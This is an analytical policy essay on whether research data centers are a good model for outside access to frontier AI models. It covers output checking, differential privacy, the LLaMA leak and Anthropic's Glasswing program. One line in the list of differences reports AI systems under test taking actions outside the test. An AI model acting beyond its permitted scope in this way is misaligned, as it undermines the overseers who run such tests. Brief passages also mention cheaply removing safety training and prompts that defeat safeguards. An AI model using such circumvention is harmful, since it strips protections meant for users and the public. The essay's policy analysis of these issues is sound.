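# Why research data centers are an imperfect model for outside access to frontier AI models

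## What research data centers do and why they are proposed as a model for AI access

Many of the most capable general-purpose AI models are closed. Their developers keep them on their own machines, and outsiders type questions and read the replies. This access is often too limited for studying a model. A researcher who wants to know why a model gives a false answer, or how it would behave without its safety training, needs deeper access. Companies hesitate to grant it, partly because someone might misuse it and partly because someone might steal the model.

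Statistical agencies have long held records about people and firms that researchers want to study but the agencies are not allowed to publish. They provide access through research data centers, which are controlled settings where approved researchers analyze confidential records and take out only results that have been checked. Some countries call these centers trusted research environments or enclaves, and they are unrelated to the data centers that house servers. Several writers on AI policy have looked to such arrangements as a template for outside study of closed AI models, though how well the template fits is an open question.

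A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and the provider is the company that developed it and controls access to it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the provider seeing what they do. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, which changes its behavior. Under hosted access, people use the model on the provider's machines through an interface (an API) and never receive the weights. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what users can get from a model. The provider keeps control of the safeguards under hosted access but permanently loses it by publishing the weights.

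### What researchers ask for

The usual list of access types goes back to Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They examined 66 AI safety papers for what each team had done with its model, and they interviewed 12 AI researchers. The list has four ways of working with a model:

- Sampling is sending prompts and collecting replies, usually in bulk by a program. A deeper version also shows the probabilities that the model gave to each possible next word.
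- Fine-tuning lets the researcher train the provider's model further and watch what changes.
- Inspecting means reading the model's internals, such as the weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer.
- Modifying means changing those internals while the model runs, for example setting one part to zero to see which behavior disappears.

Bucknall and Trager add a category they call "meta" for information about the model: its training data, its design, snapshots from earlier in training, and models of other sizes from the same family.

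The access a project needs depends on its question. Tests of what a model can do mostly rely on sampling. Almost three quarters of the papers on alignment (making models behave as their users intend) involved fine-tuning. Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally, needs the most access because its methods read and change the model's internals. None of the 19 alignment papers or 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone. Most of these teams belonged to the organization that had built the model, and most of the others used models whose weights anyone could download. Seven of the interviewees, all academics, said that access largely determined which projects they took on.

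Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organizations and added papers that cited them, so the large share of in-house work in these counts partly reflects where they looked. They collected the papers in April 2023 and drew up the list for language models of that time. It has no entry for what a model may do with tools or networks during a study, an omission that seemed harmless at the time. In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) reuse the list but call such taxonomies provisional. They also warn that the types are not fully separate, since a user may be able to work out one component of a model through access to another.

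This overlap matters because of the risk of theft. According to Bucknall and Trager, a person with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights without great difficulty. The "research API" they recommend offers fine-tuning, probabilities and stable model versions, but it excludes inspecting and modifying the model's internals because they consider the internals too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. The best-known proposal for researcher access therefore omits the access that interpretability researchers need most.

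### One visit to a research data center

An economist who wants to know whether small manufacturers lay off workers when a large customer closes needs confidential records that link employers to their employees. In the United States, she would apply to the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which the U.S. Census Bureau describes in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) as a joint operation of the Bureau and its partner institutions.

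The researcher first contacts the administrator of the center where she hopes to work. The administrator will probably ask for two or three pages covering her questions, the datasets, her method and the statistics she plans to take out of the center, as the Census Bureau explains in its *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026). The administrator then considers whether the project is feasible, fits the Bureau's mandate, and is likely to benefit the Bureau's own programs under Title 13 of the U.S. Code. Next, the researcher submits a full proposal through the Standard Application Process, a common federal portal, following the Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2024).

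The agency that owns the data decides whether to approve an application, based on its scientific merit and whether it shows a real need for non-public records. The agency can also suspend the process. According to a notice in the NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026), the National Center for Education Statistics has stopped accepting new applications and paused its review of pending ones.

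If the agency approves, the economist undergoes a background investigation. If she passes, she receives Special Sworn Status, which makes her an unpaid Census Bureau employee. Georgetown FSRDC (2019), one of the centers, told prospective users to expect a camera in the lab and to leave their electronic devices outside. The center has 12 workstations connected to the network's servers, according to Virginia Tech's *Restricted Microdata Program*. Researchers had no email or web access inside, according to an archived U.S. Census Bureau page from 2008. The Bureau now offers virtual access in some cases, according to its *Restricted-Use Data Application Process*, so not all researchers have to work in the physical room.

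The researcher runs her analysis and asks to take the results home. Bureau staff then review the results before releasing them, a step called output checking. They look for disclosure, where a reader could learn something confidential about an identifiable person or firm. Their techniques range from rules about small counts to differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise. At the Chicago center, the review can take three weeks or longer, and researchers may not remove intermediate results or simple tables, according to UIC's *Chicago Research Data Center*. The released results may be one page of regression coefficients.

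Data managers often describe such an arrangement with the Five Safes, a checklist that began at Britain's Office for National Statistics:

- Safe projects: the agency approves only lawful uses with a worthwhile purpose.
- Safe people: the researchers have the training and the legal obligations to handle the records properly.
- Safe data: the records hold no more identifying detail than the project needs.
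- Safe settings: the room or remote system prevents researchers from copying records out.
- Safe outputs: the results that leave disclose nothing confidential about anyone.

The items compensate for one another. The economist's records have to stay detailed because a blurred version would not answer her question, so protecting them depends more on the room and the output check.

### Who draws the comparison, and for what

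Most later proposals build on a concept from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), in which developers offer controlled interactions with an AI system instead of handing it out. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and prevent them from altering or reverse engineering it to get around the restrictions. In a companion post, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane explicitly links this idea to data access. He suggests that researchers could study a model's internals remotely by sending in code and getting back the results, much as analysts study health datasets under privacy protection. He borrows the principle that a researcher can learn from an object without possessing it. He does not claim that the technique is ready, and he leaves open how much of a model's inner workings a provider can expose before an attacker could steal the model.

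Research data centers are also an imperfect model because the stated aim of structured access is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely. Someone who illegitimately obtains a health dataset can expose or exploit the patients in it, but does not gain a general ability to do harm elsewhere.

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies technical tools for protecting data to the governance of AI models. It starts from two problems that records and models share. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can pass it on. The bundling problem is that the information someone wants to share comes attached to information they don't. For example, a driver's licence proves the holder's age but also shows an address. Cryptography can separate the two, so that a bar learns only that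 the customer is old enough. Similarly, an auditor could learn how biased a model is without seeing its weights. The paper cites the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes as a precedent. This project of Twitter, Microsoft and three governments planned to let outside researchers audit the companies' recommender systems with software originally written for privacy-preserving machine learning.

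Bluemke and colleagues discuss the limits briefly and mostly in technical terms. Some of the encryption methods need heavy computation even for simple tasks, and general-purpose software was still missing when they wrote. They also describe recursive oversight, a problem in which the body overseeing access learns enough to misuse it. Their claim that API access solves the copy problem looks too strong. Bucknall and Trager note that developers can cheaply train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, so some capability gets out through sampling alone. The licence example also has a weakness when applied to models. A licence holder can show their age while hiding their address because the two are separate facts. Knowledge of how a pathogen spreads cannot be split this way, because a vaccine designer and an attacker may want the same sentence.

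Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, focus more on who decides which researchers get access. They reviewed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that the companies themselves controlled access and could favor research that suited their priorities. For example, Anthropic's program for outside researchers gave $1,000 in credits at the time but no fine-tuning and no exemption from the usage policy. Harrington and Vermeulen want an independent body to vet researchers and authorize access. They also suggest a secure environment for deeper kinds of study, which could be a special API, a query system or on-site terminals.

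Harrington and Vermeulen are also more open than the other writers about where such a program does not belong. They say researchers who want to test a product the public already uses should go through the ordinary public interface, because a company might serve them a slightly different model through the research channel. Much research on these models involves no personal data, which they call an important difference from research on social media, though there are exceptions, as when a model repeats personal details from its training data. They also doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough, because the UK's AI Safety Institute had trouble getting models before release.

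The American data centers do not provide the independent referee that Harrington and Vermeulen are looking for, because there, too, the owner of the data rules on each application. But that owner is the Census Bureau, a public agency that has to show a benefit to its own statistical programs, and the economist's findings about manufacturers do not threaten its revenue.

### Five claimed differences

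Critics of the comparison can point to four differences between confidential records and frontier models, and events in 2026 suggested a fifth. All five claims need testing, and none is obviously true in every case.

1. The harm is a new capability. A data center guards against disclosure about someone. Access to a model may instead give uplift, the increase in what a person can do because of the model. The relevant quantity is then marginal risk: what the access adds beyond what other available tools and information already allow.
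2. The results can be dangerous in themselves. A table that identifies nobody has passed the data center's main test. A research artifact (anything a study produces, including text, datasets, code and altered models) may identify nobody and still tell a reader how to defeat a safeguard.
3. The computing is expensive. A regression on business records costs little to run. Large experiments on a frontier model use costly machines that the provider could otherwise put to commercial use.
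4. The thing under protection belongs to the provider. Agencies protect records on behalf of the people and firms described in them. A provider protects its own trade secret, commercially valuable information that the law shields while its owner keeps it secret, and the provider is often the subject of the research as well.
5. The system under study can act. Records stay where the agency puts them. In 2026, AI systems under test took actions outside the test.

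Even if all five claims are correct, they may not count equally against the comparison. A difference defeats the comparison when one of the Five Safes can no longer work, however strictly anyone applies it. For example, if no reviewer could tell a harmless result from a dangerous one, output checking would fail however long the review took. Other differences only change the design. The agency may need a reviewer with other expertise, a bigger budget, or a different body to make the decision, but the sequence of application, vetting, controlled analysis and checked release stays the same. The cost of computing at first seems to be a difference of this second kind, because someone has to pay for it but the safeguards can still work.

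Whether a research data center is a good model may also depend on the type of access. A researcher who only samples from a model with its safeguards on gets little that a paying customer doesn't, so a data center would be needlessly elaborate. If she fine-tunes the model or reads its activations, she can learn much more, but she can also take much more information away with her.

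## Census and statistics offices: limiting what is revealed about a person or firm

### The promise and the law behind it

The rules of a research data center come from an agency's promise to the people and firms that answered its questions. In the United States, the promise rests on Title 13 of the U.S. Code. Officials may use the answers only for statistical purposes and may not publish anything that identifies a person or business. They may show individual returns only to sworn officers and employees, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's handbook for researchers, so a university economist has to join the Bureau's staff before she can see a record. A broader federal law, reproduced in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency*, lets agencies admit outside researchers as "agents" who do only statistical work under the agency's control.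 Applicants give fingerprints, and the whole process can take 12 to 24 weeks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Census Bureau's *Title 13 and the Enterprise Statistics Program*, a web page archived in 2012, gives respondents a simpler version. It says that no government agency or court can use their personal information against them, and that everyone with access takes a lifetime oath to protect it. The Bureau also has a practical reason to keep this promise, since fewer people would probably answer the next survey if it published a confidential record, even by accident. It therefore tries to avoid even the appearance of disclosure, and it treats even a firm's presence in the data as confidential.

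A researcher who discloses confidential information faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. The Bureau also punishes releases that did no harm. If the economist emails a coauthor a regression table before staff have cleared it, the Bureau suspends her access even if the table reveals nothing confidential. A second offense brings a one-year ban on applying for new projects, and a third brings a lifetime ban. If the table did reveal something confidential, the Bureau suspends her status immediately and may refer the case for prosecution. Two breaches within twelve months can close the center, which gives the host university a reason to watch its own researchers.

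The Bureau needs these penalties because the room cannot prevent all misuse. Shen and Vilhuber, in *Physically Protecting Sensitive Data*, count misuse by authorized users as an inherent risk of letting outsiders in. A terminal without a hard drive stops the economist from saving a file, but she can still remember a number, so the Bureau forbids her to write an uncleared result in an email, even from memory. The same rule would give less protection in research on AI models. A remembered payroll figure mostly does harm when she passes it on or acts against that one firm. If she remembers a method for getting past a model's safeguards, she can use it herself against people who have no connection to the study, and nobody at the center would know.

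Britain has a similar arrangement under two laws, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework*. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share de-identified information with accredited researchers for research in the public good. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 gives approved researchers access to unpublished data at the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Researchers access these data through the ONS's Secure Research Service, an online portal. The ONS had been preparing to move to a newer platform, but it now plans to run the service indefinitely, according to a July 2025 note on ADR UK's *Integrated Data Service achieves accreditation* (2023).

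Every member of a British team working under the 2017 Act needs accreditation, which requires Safe Researcher Training, according to the UK Data Service's *Apply to access ONS data*. Before the team sees the data, a processor removes the details that identify people. The records still aren't anonymous, because a file without names may show that a factory in a small town employs 900 people, and anyone who lives there knows which factory it is. The processor therefore has to check whatever researchers keep or publish, to reduce the risk of re-identification or what the UK government calls "other misuses of the data".

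"Other misuses" could cover a dangerous result, but the ONS states the purpose of the check more narrowly. Under its version of the Five Safes, the checklist introduced above, staff check outputs to make sure that they cannot identify anyone in the data. The ONS also tells data owners that the checklist gives them complete assurance. Felix Ritchie, an economist who has written much of the literature on the Five Safes, makes a more modest claim. His paper *The ‘Five Safes’* presents the list as a way to structure thinking about access, and *Five Safes*, by Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, calls it a tool for simplifying decisions that have legal, technical, statistical and human parts.

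In *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, Ritchie and Tava phrase the five items as questions. The project question is whether the use is appropriate and whether it brings public benefit or excessive risk, so a committee could refuse a study of toxins as too risky. The output question is only whether products such as tables of statistics protect confidentiality, which leaves no room to consider hazard.

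### What output checkers look for

Checkers in both countries first compare the result with the approved project. The Census Bureau will not release findings outside the approved topic, and ONS officers check each output against the project's aims, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. This check catches unexpected results, including dangerous ones, but not a dangerous result that the project set out to find.

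Then they look for disclosure, which the Census Bureau defines broadly. Disclosure occurs whenever a reader can estimate a respondent's figure more accurately than before, even if the estimate is not exact. For example, a competitor might be able to work out a firm's payroll to within a few percent.

The simplest protection agencies use is to require a minimum number of contributors to each table cell. If a cell contains one firm, it shows that firm's answer. If it contains two, each firm can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The Bureau keeps some of its thresholds secret, so this example assumes a minimum of ten firms.

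A minimum count is easy to get around by subtracting one table from another, which statisticians call differencing. Suppose one table gives the total payroll of 12 firms as $48.0 million, and a second gives the total for 11 of the same firms as $45.5 million. Both tables pass the ten-firm rule, but anyone who has both can work out that the twelfth firm's payroll is $2.5 million.

The Census Bureau deals with differencing by treating the leftover group as a separate sample, which its *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) calls an implicit sample. In the handbook's example, one sample has 1,270 observations and a second has 750, all of which also belong to the first. The implicit sample is the other 520. A researcher who wants the same estimate for both samples has to show that the 520 also pass the rules. In the payroll case, the implicit sample is one firm, so the second table stays in the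 data center.

The researcher must look for these leftovers across her current request, her earlier releases, other researchers' projects and the Bureau's own publications. That is a lot to search, but she knows to look for two groups, one inside the other, with the same statistic reported for each. A researcher checking for dangerous information might have to compare her result with the whole scientific literature, and she would have no test as simple as subtraction to identify which combinations matter.

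Withholding a number, which agencies call suppression, can fail in the same way. Suppose a county's manufacturers have a total payroll of $48.0 million, and the agency publishes $20.0 million for food and $25.5 million for metals but hides the figure for the only other industry. A reader can subtract and get $2.5 million again. To protect the hidden cell, the agency has to hide a second one, even though publishing that cell would have been harmless by itself.

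Business data need another rule, because a few large firms can dominate a total. Suppose that the largest of the 12 firms pays $30 million, the second pays $12 million, and the other ten share the remaining $6 million. The second firm can subtract its own $12 million from the published $48 million, so it knows that the largest firm pays at most $36 million, which is 20% above the true figure. Under the Bureau's p-percent rule, a cell discloses confidential information if the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest one's contribution to within p percent. This cell would fail if p were 25 and pass if p were 10. A related rule limits the share of the total that can come from the n largest contributors. Here the top two account for 87.5%, so the cell would fail if the limit for two contributors were 85%.

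Checkers also rely on knowing how each type of result tends to reveal confidential information. The UK Data Service's *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* has separate entries for percentiles, histograms, regressions, maps, survival curves and more. A plot of residuals, the gaps between a statistical model's predictions and the actual values, has one dot for every firm, so the Census Bureau does not release such plots. A researcher who needs only the direction of an effect and whether it is statistically significant can use a faster review.

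The Bureau also considers the total amount a project has released from the same sample, so a researcher can't avoid extra scrutiny by splitting a large request into small ones. Trained officers clear ordinary requests and send large or unfamiliar ones to a Disclosure Review Board. A reviewer of research on AI models would probably have to send requests to such a board more often, because so many of the results would be unfamiliar.

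### Differential privacy

The rules above deal with attacks that someone has already thought of. Differential privacy puts a general limit on how much any single record can affect what an agency publishes.

Let D be the confidential dataset, and let D′ be a neighboring dataset, which differs from D in one record. M is the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, using some randomness, and S is any set of results that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every pair of neighboring datasets and every S:

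P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

So any published result is almost as likely without a firm's record in the data as with it. The two probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1. Suppose a bank will refuse the twelfth firm a loan if the published statistics make it look weak, and that there is a 10% chance of this when the firm's record is not in the data. Adding the record can raise that chance to about 11% at most.

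Agencies achieve this by adding random noise. One firm can change a count of firms by at most one, so the agency can add noise from a Laplace distribution (symmetric, with a sharp peak at zero) of scale 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the typical error is around ten firms, which is negligible in a count of 12,000 but makes a count of 12 useless. Payroll is harder because a single firm can change the total by its entire payroll. If the agency caps each firm's contribution at $20 million, the noise at ε = 0.1 has a scale of $200 million, several times the $48 million that the 12 firms pay together. The method works best for large groups in which no single firm contributes much to the total, but the groups in business data are often small or dominated by a few firms.

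The losses from several releases add up, a property called composition. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 each give at most ε = 1 in total. The factor is then e^1, or about 2.7, so the firm's 10% chance of losing its loan could rise to 27%. An agency can therefore set a total budget for ε and stop publishing when it reaches it. The Bureau's running count of each project's output is a rough version of this idea without the arithmetic. The bound holds whatever else the attacker knows, and no later analysis of the published results can weaken it.

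Differential privacy puts no limit on learning general facts. Suppose the economist finds that small manufacturers usually lay off workers after losing a large customer. A bank could use her finding against a small manufacturer whose record was never in the data. The definition permits this because statistics would be pointless if nobody could learn anything general from them.

Much of the danger in AI research comes from general facts. A way to make a pathogen more infectious, or a type of prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models, is useful because it works beyond the case studied. Differential privacy hides particular facts so that general ones can be released, but a reviewer worried about hazard would often want to withhold the general facts and release the particular ones.

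### Looking for a counterpart for hazard

A measure of hazard with the same kind of guarantee would need someone or something to protect, a definition of neighboring datasets, and losses that can be summed. The Census Bureau can list everyone it protects because they are the people and firms in its records, but the possible victims of a dangerous capability are not in any dataset. A provider could instead list the information it must not release, such as fifty laboratory steps it considers dangerous. But the list itself would be hazardous, and it would miss steps nobody had recognized as dangerous.

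Neighboring datasets are harder to define for a model. One option is to compare it with another model trained on the same data minus a single document. Training with differential privacy in this sense can stop a model from revealing one patient's record, but it does little about dangerous knowledge, because many documents repeat it. The guarantee weakens quickly as the datasets differ by more documents, with the factor rising from e^ε for one document to e^(kε) for k documents. If 1,000 papers describe a technique and ε is 0.1, the factor is e^100, a 44-digit number, so the bound provides no meaningful protection.

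Another option is to compare the original model with a version that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A study would count as safe if its published results were almost equally likely whichever of the two models the researcher had used. This is closer to what a reviewer wants, but somebody has to build the second model and show that the knowledge is gone. The definition would also block studies of the hazard itself. For example, a researcher who asks whether a model can help design a pathogen learns something only if the two models would give different answers. Differential privacy similarly blocks a study of one particular firm, but economists rarely need such a study, whereas safety researchers often need to study the particular danger.

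A third option leaves the model aside and compares an attacker's chance of success with and without the research artifact. The ratio of the two chances would play the role of e^ε. This ratio expresses marginal risk as a formula and is probably the most natural counterpart. An experiment could estimate it by giving one group the artifact and another ordinary internet access, then having both attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

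The experiment would have to be enormous to support a strict limit. Suppose that 1% of people succeed without the artifact. A limit of ε = 0.1 means that at most 1.1% may succeed with it. To tell 1.0% from 1.1% by the usual statistical standards, the experimenter would need about 160,000 people in each group. An agency using differential privacy needs no experiment, because it chooses the noise and can prove the bound in advance. Smaller experiments could still detect large increases that a reviewer would want to know about, such as an artifact making an attacker ten times as likely to succeed. But they would measure the effect only for one group of people with the tools of that day, and a later tool could make the same artifact more useful.

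The requirement that losses add up causes the most trouble. Suppose someone has split a dangerous procedure into two documents, each useless without the other. A person with neither document or only one succeeds 1% of the time, while a person with both succeeds 40% of the time. Each release alone has a measured loss of zero, so the total should be zero, but releasing both makes success forty times as likely.

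A reviewer could try to fix this by requiring, as differential privacy does, that the limit hold whatever the attacker already knows. The second document would then fail, because it takes someone who has the first from 1% to 40%. But almost everything else would fail too. Some attacker may lack only the boiling point of a common solvent, and a school textbook would give that person a huge increase. The Census Bureau can plan for the best-informed attacker because noise hides one record among thousands of others. The reviewer cannot use the same method, because blurring a true sentence about chemistry would make it useless to the chemist.

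Despite these arguments, a formal measure of hazard may still be possible, perhaps in a narrow setting such as a model that answers only yes-or-no questions about a fixed list of topics. But a reviewer can't just replace "record" with "capability" in the mathematics of differential privacy and expect the guarantee to hold.

### How much the data centers rely on formal guarantees

The lack of such a guarantee does not rule out output checking for AI research, since most of the checking in research data centers lacks one too. In 2023 the Census Bureau said that it was moving toward methods with mathematical proofs of privacy, but it still cleared many researchers' requests with what it called legacy methods: minimum counts, rounding, concentration ratios and withheld cells. Even in the 2020 census, the Bureau added noise to the detailed data that states use to redraw voting districts but not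 to the state totals that decide seats in Congress, according to Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026).

In June 2026 the U.S. government moved further from formal methods. *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a Department of Commerce order, bars the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding noise to any statistical product. The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding or using broader categories. They may withhold numbers only as a last resort. The department argues that noise reduced public trust in the statistics.

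Coarsening would help in the payroll example. If the Bureau rounded both totals to the nearest $5 million, they would read $50 million and $45 million, and a reader could conclude only that the twelfth firm pays between nothing and $10 million. But more tables that overlap in different ways can narrow the range. In Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*, Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist who advised the Bureau on differential privacy, said that people can often reverse coarsening and suppression, and that this was much of the reason for research on differential privacy. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, add that the order brings back something close to the standards of the 1980 census, although the Bureau's own simulated attacks have shown that those standards are insufficient.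 Vadhan, Johnson and Bowen have the better argument about privacy. The department has a point about accuracy, at least for small groups, where noise does the most damage. But coarsening serves those groups no better, and Bureau officials have conceded that they will have to stop publishing some data altogether.

The order covers only what the Bureau itself publishes, not an outside researcher's report from a research data center. The researcher may still use other methods, with a disclaimer that the views are her own, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). So an economist who studies a thinly populated area may still have to add noise to her estimates, even though the Bureau cannot add any to its own tables for the same area.

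Research data centers use rules of thumb and leave hard cases to a board. A reviewer of AI research could do the same, but would lack rules that are as easy to apply consistently. The data centers' rules all depend on counting contributors or measuring their shares, so two checkers who count the firms behind a table will get the same number, while two biologists who read the same paragraph about a virus may disagree about how dangerous it is. The reviewer would therefore have to make the kind of judgment the board makes, without the simple rules that keep most requests away from the board.

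### The secrets of firms

Protecting commercial property does not fully distinguish AI providers from statistical agencies. The American centers hold business records as well as personal ones, and Title 13 protects an "establishment" in the same sentence as an individual. The records include payroll, employment and federal tax information, much of which a competitor would like to see. Even the copy of a census form that a firm keeps in its own files is immune from legal process, and nobody can use it as evidence without the firm's consent. Research data centers therefore have long experience in letting outsiders analyze the commercial secrets of companies that never chose to work with them.

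Formal privacy has played a small part in protecting business data. The Census Bureau protects most of its economic indicators by suppression, so the 2026 order does not affect them. It had used noise for County Business Patterns, a set of local statistics on employers, and is looking for an alternative. For now, the Bureau's guide to the subject, *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy*, carries a notice that its information is out of date.

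But the centers protect a firm by hiding it among other firms, and this would not work for a frontier model. A finding about one provider's model is a finding about one company, so under the rules above it is a table cell with a count of one, and a checker would have to refuse it. Combining several providers in one table would hardly help, because there are few of them and one or two might dominate the result. It would also defeat the purpose of the research, since a reader who learns that one of five unnamed models gives dangerous medical advice cannot tell which model to avoid.

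Title 13's promise to respondents causes a similar difficulty. The law prohibits anyone from using a firm's answers to the Census Bureau to make decisions about that particular business. Outside research on AI models is often meant to lead to such decisions. A regulator might delay a release, or a hospital might choose a different product. An agency that made AI providers the same promise would get franker cooperation, but it would have to withhold the most useful findings from the people who could act on them.

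A center for AI research would therefore need its own rule about commercial secrets. The rule could, for example, let the provider keep the weights and training methods confidential but allow researchers to name the model and publish how it performed. A checker could apply this rule without counting firms. But someone would have to decide what counts as confidential, and the provider would have an obvious interest in including embarrassing results.

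## Meta's LLaMA and Anthropic's Mythos: giving selected outsiders a capable model

Statistical agencies give researchers access to confidential records in two main ways. They can license a file, which the researcher keeps on a secured computer at her own institution, or they can admit her to a research data center. AI companies have tried both approaches with capable models. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers under a license, and in 2026 Anthropic let chosen organizations use its Mythos models under hosted access. If access to a model spreads a capability, whereas access to records risks a disclosure, these two cases should show the difference.

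### The licensed file: LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023. The largest had 65 billion weights. The license allowed only noncommercial research. Academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided each application case by case. Successful applicants received the weights, so they could fine-tune the models or study their internals without asking Meta again.

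A week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies, but it could not delete the copies on private computers. It kept vetting new applicants, although anyone it refused could now get the same files elsewhere.

The models became more useful soon after the leak. LLaMA was trained to continue text and was poor at following instructions. In mid-March a Stanford team fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 examples of instructions and replies generated with an OpenAI model. The resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like a commercial chatbot, and the team estimated the total cost at under $600. Alpaca did not depend on the leak, but the team published its data and code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

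In June 2023 two U.S. senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA. They were worried about fraud, spam, malware and harassment. For example, they said ChatGPT refused to write a message from someone posing as a person's son in need of money, while LLaMA wrote it. They also mentioned privacy, but most of their concerns were about what people could do with the model rather than what it revealed about anyone.

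If a licensed file on 20,000 survey respondents had leaked in the same way, the agency would have known who was at risk and could have warned them. Some might have suffered badly, for example if an employer learned of an illness, but the file could expose only those 20,000 people and perhaps their relatives. LLaMA's possible victims were people with no connection to the model who might receive a fraudulent message, so Meta could not have listed or warned them. Their number depended on what strangers did with the model.

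This evidence supports the claim on who is harmed and how far the harm can spread, but less so on whether anyone can undo the harm. The copies cannot be recovered after either leak. But a leaked model matters less once people can legally get a better one. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of Llama 2 under a license that allowed most commercial uses, and after that a copy of the first LLaMA gave an attacker little that Meta was not already offering. A diagnosis stays true, and no later event makes its disclosure harmless, so in this respect the respondents would have been worse off than the public was after the LLaMA leak.

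### Why no catastrophe followed

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to the leak. Analysts who think in terms of marginal risk find this unsurprising. In March 2023 anyone could already download BLOOM, a larger though generally weaker model from an international research collaboration, or use ChatGPT with its safeguards on.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a procedure in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst should first name a specific threat, then establish how serious it is without open models and how well existing defenses handle it. She should then look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily defenders could respond to it, and state her assumptions. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps, leaving too little evidence to determine how much risk open models added.

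The senators' example shows why the steps matter. A swindler can write a plea for money from a supposed son without any help. The harder parts of the fraud are finding a victim and collecting the money, and spam filters and banks work against the swindler whether a person or a model wrote the message. LLaMA made such messages easier to write in large numbers or in a language the swindler does not speak. This increases the risk of fraud, but by much less than if swindlers could not write the messages without a model.

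The U.S. government took a similar view for a time. Toh and Jain (2026) report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and act as capabilities grew.

The harmless outcome of the LLaMA leak in 2023 is weak evidence about leaks of weights in general, since LLaMA could not do much that was dangerous. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, its June 2026 model, finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If the weights of such a model leaked, whoever held them could probably also remove its safety training. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model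 for less than $200 of computing. They add that testing a model before publishing it reveals little about the altered versions that others will make.

### Hosted access for defenders: Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. It still gave some organizations access because people who maintain software can use the model to find the same flaws an attacker could find with it.

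The 11 outside launch partners included Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software received access. They used the model through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The weights stayed on the hosts' machines, as confidential records stay with a statistical agency. But the partners could use the model outside a supervised room and take away its answers without anyone checking them first.

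In early June Anthropic extended the project from about 50 partners to roughly 200. By then the first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). New partners had to meet security requirements, but that was not enough to get in. Anthropic also wanted organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and it estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

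This test differs from the one at a research data center. The Census Bureau asks whether a project has scientific merit and needs non-public records. A university group that studies why models deceive their users might do well on that test, but it would not have qualified for Glasswing because it runs no software that a hundred million people depend on. The partners also received permission to use the model, which is not the same as permission to study it. In the terms of Bucknall and Trager's list, they could sample from a model that refused less often, but the published offer did not include fine-tuning or inspection of the internals.

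On June 9 Anthropic introduced a second version of the arrangement. It released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in selected areas. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to train another model on Fable's answers. When a classifier detects one, an older, weaker model answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

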